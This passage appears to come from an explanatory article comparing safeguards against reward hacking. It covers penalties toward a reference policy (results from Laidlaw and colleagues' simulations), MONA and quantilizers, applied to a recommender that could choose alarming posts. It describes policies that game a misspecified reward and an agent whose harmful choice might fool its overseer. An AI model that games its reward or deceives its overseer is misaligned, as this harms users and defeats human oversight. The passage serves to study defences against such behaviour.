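Laidlaw and colleagues also find that the results depend on whether the penalty covers only actions or also the states they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time this pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. An assistant that changed a user's views a little each day could likewise have a large effect even though each reply looked normal. The table shows the true reward in three of their simulations, where higher is better.

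| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |

Without a penalty, every trained policy did much worse than the reference policy. Penalising actions alone helped in traffic control but did not improve on the reference policy in the other two tasks. These results are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength tried. A designer who couldn't see the true reward would not know which strength to choose.

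In a chatbot experiment, each conversation was a single step, so the two kinds of penalty were equivalent. The $\chi^2$ penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the standard KL penalty and 16.37 for the reference policy. In 2024, Huang and colleagues also proposed $\chi^2$ for training chatbots, though their work is mainly theoretical.

*MONA* objects that distance from a reference policy isn't directly connected to danger, and that designers can't easily choose the strength of the penalty if they can't detect the bad behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer this with a theorem that gives the strength in terms of $r$. To estimate $r$, people could rate a sample of the reference policy's interactions for overall benefit and harm, without working out which routes the harm took. But the sample can easily miss rare harms, just as testing can miss a route that an agent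 seldom uses.

A penalty on states also covers only the states the designer records. If nobody measures anxiety, a policy that makes users anxious may pass through the same recorded states as the reference policy. Sampling from whole plans avoids this problem, because people respond to a given plan the same way whether the editors or the agent carries it out.

### The safeguards on a single case

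Suppose a plain post gets 0.2 clicks. An alarming post gets 0.3 clicks immediately, because it makes users anxious, and another 0.4 next month, because they develop a habit of checking for bad news. The designer has listed neither effect, and one in 1,000 of the editors' posts is alarming.

| Safeguard | Plain post's score | Alarming post's score | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | alarming |
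| Conservative graph, nothing cleared | 0.2 | 0.2 | either |
| MONA without approval | 0.2 | 0.3 | alarming |
| MONA, overseer adds 0.2 to the plain post | 0.4 | 0.3 | plain |
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | alarming 10% of the time |

The sealed room isn't in the table because a recommender couldn't run there. MONA removes the reward for the habit, but it works only if the overseer sees something wrong with the alarming post. If the post alarms the overseer too, and they add the 0.2 to that post instead, it gets the highest score, 0.5.

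A designer could combine the two methods by having a quantilizer rank posts by their MONA scores. Even if the alarming post fooled the overseer, the agent would choose it at most 10% of the time. MONA might also help with the quantilizer's weakness over several steps, where in the worst case every step of a harmful plan scores in the top 1%. With ordinary training, a step can score that well because of what it leads to later, but with MONA it has to do so on its immediate reward and the overseer's opinion of it. The worst case is still a factor of a million, but fewer harmful plans would come close to it.
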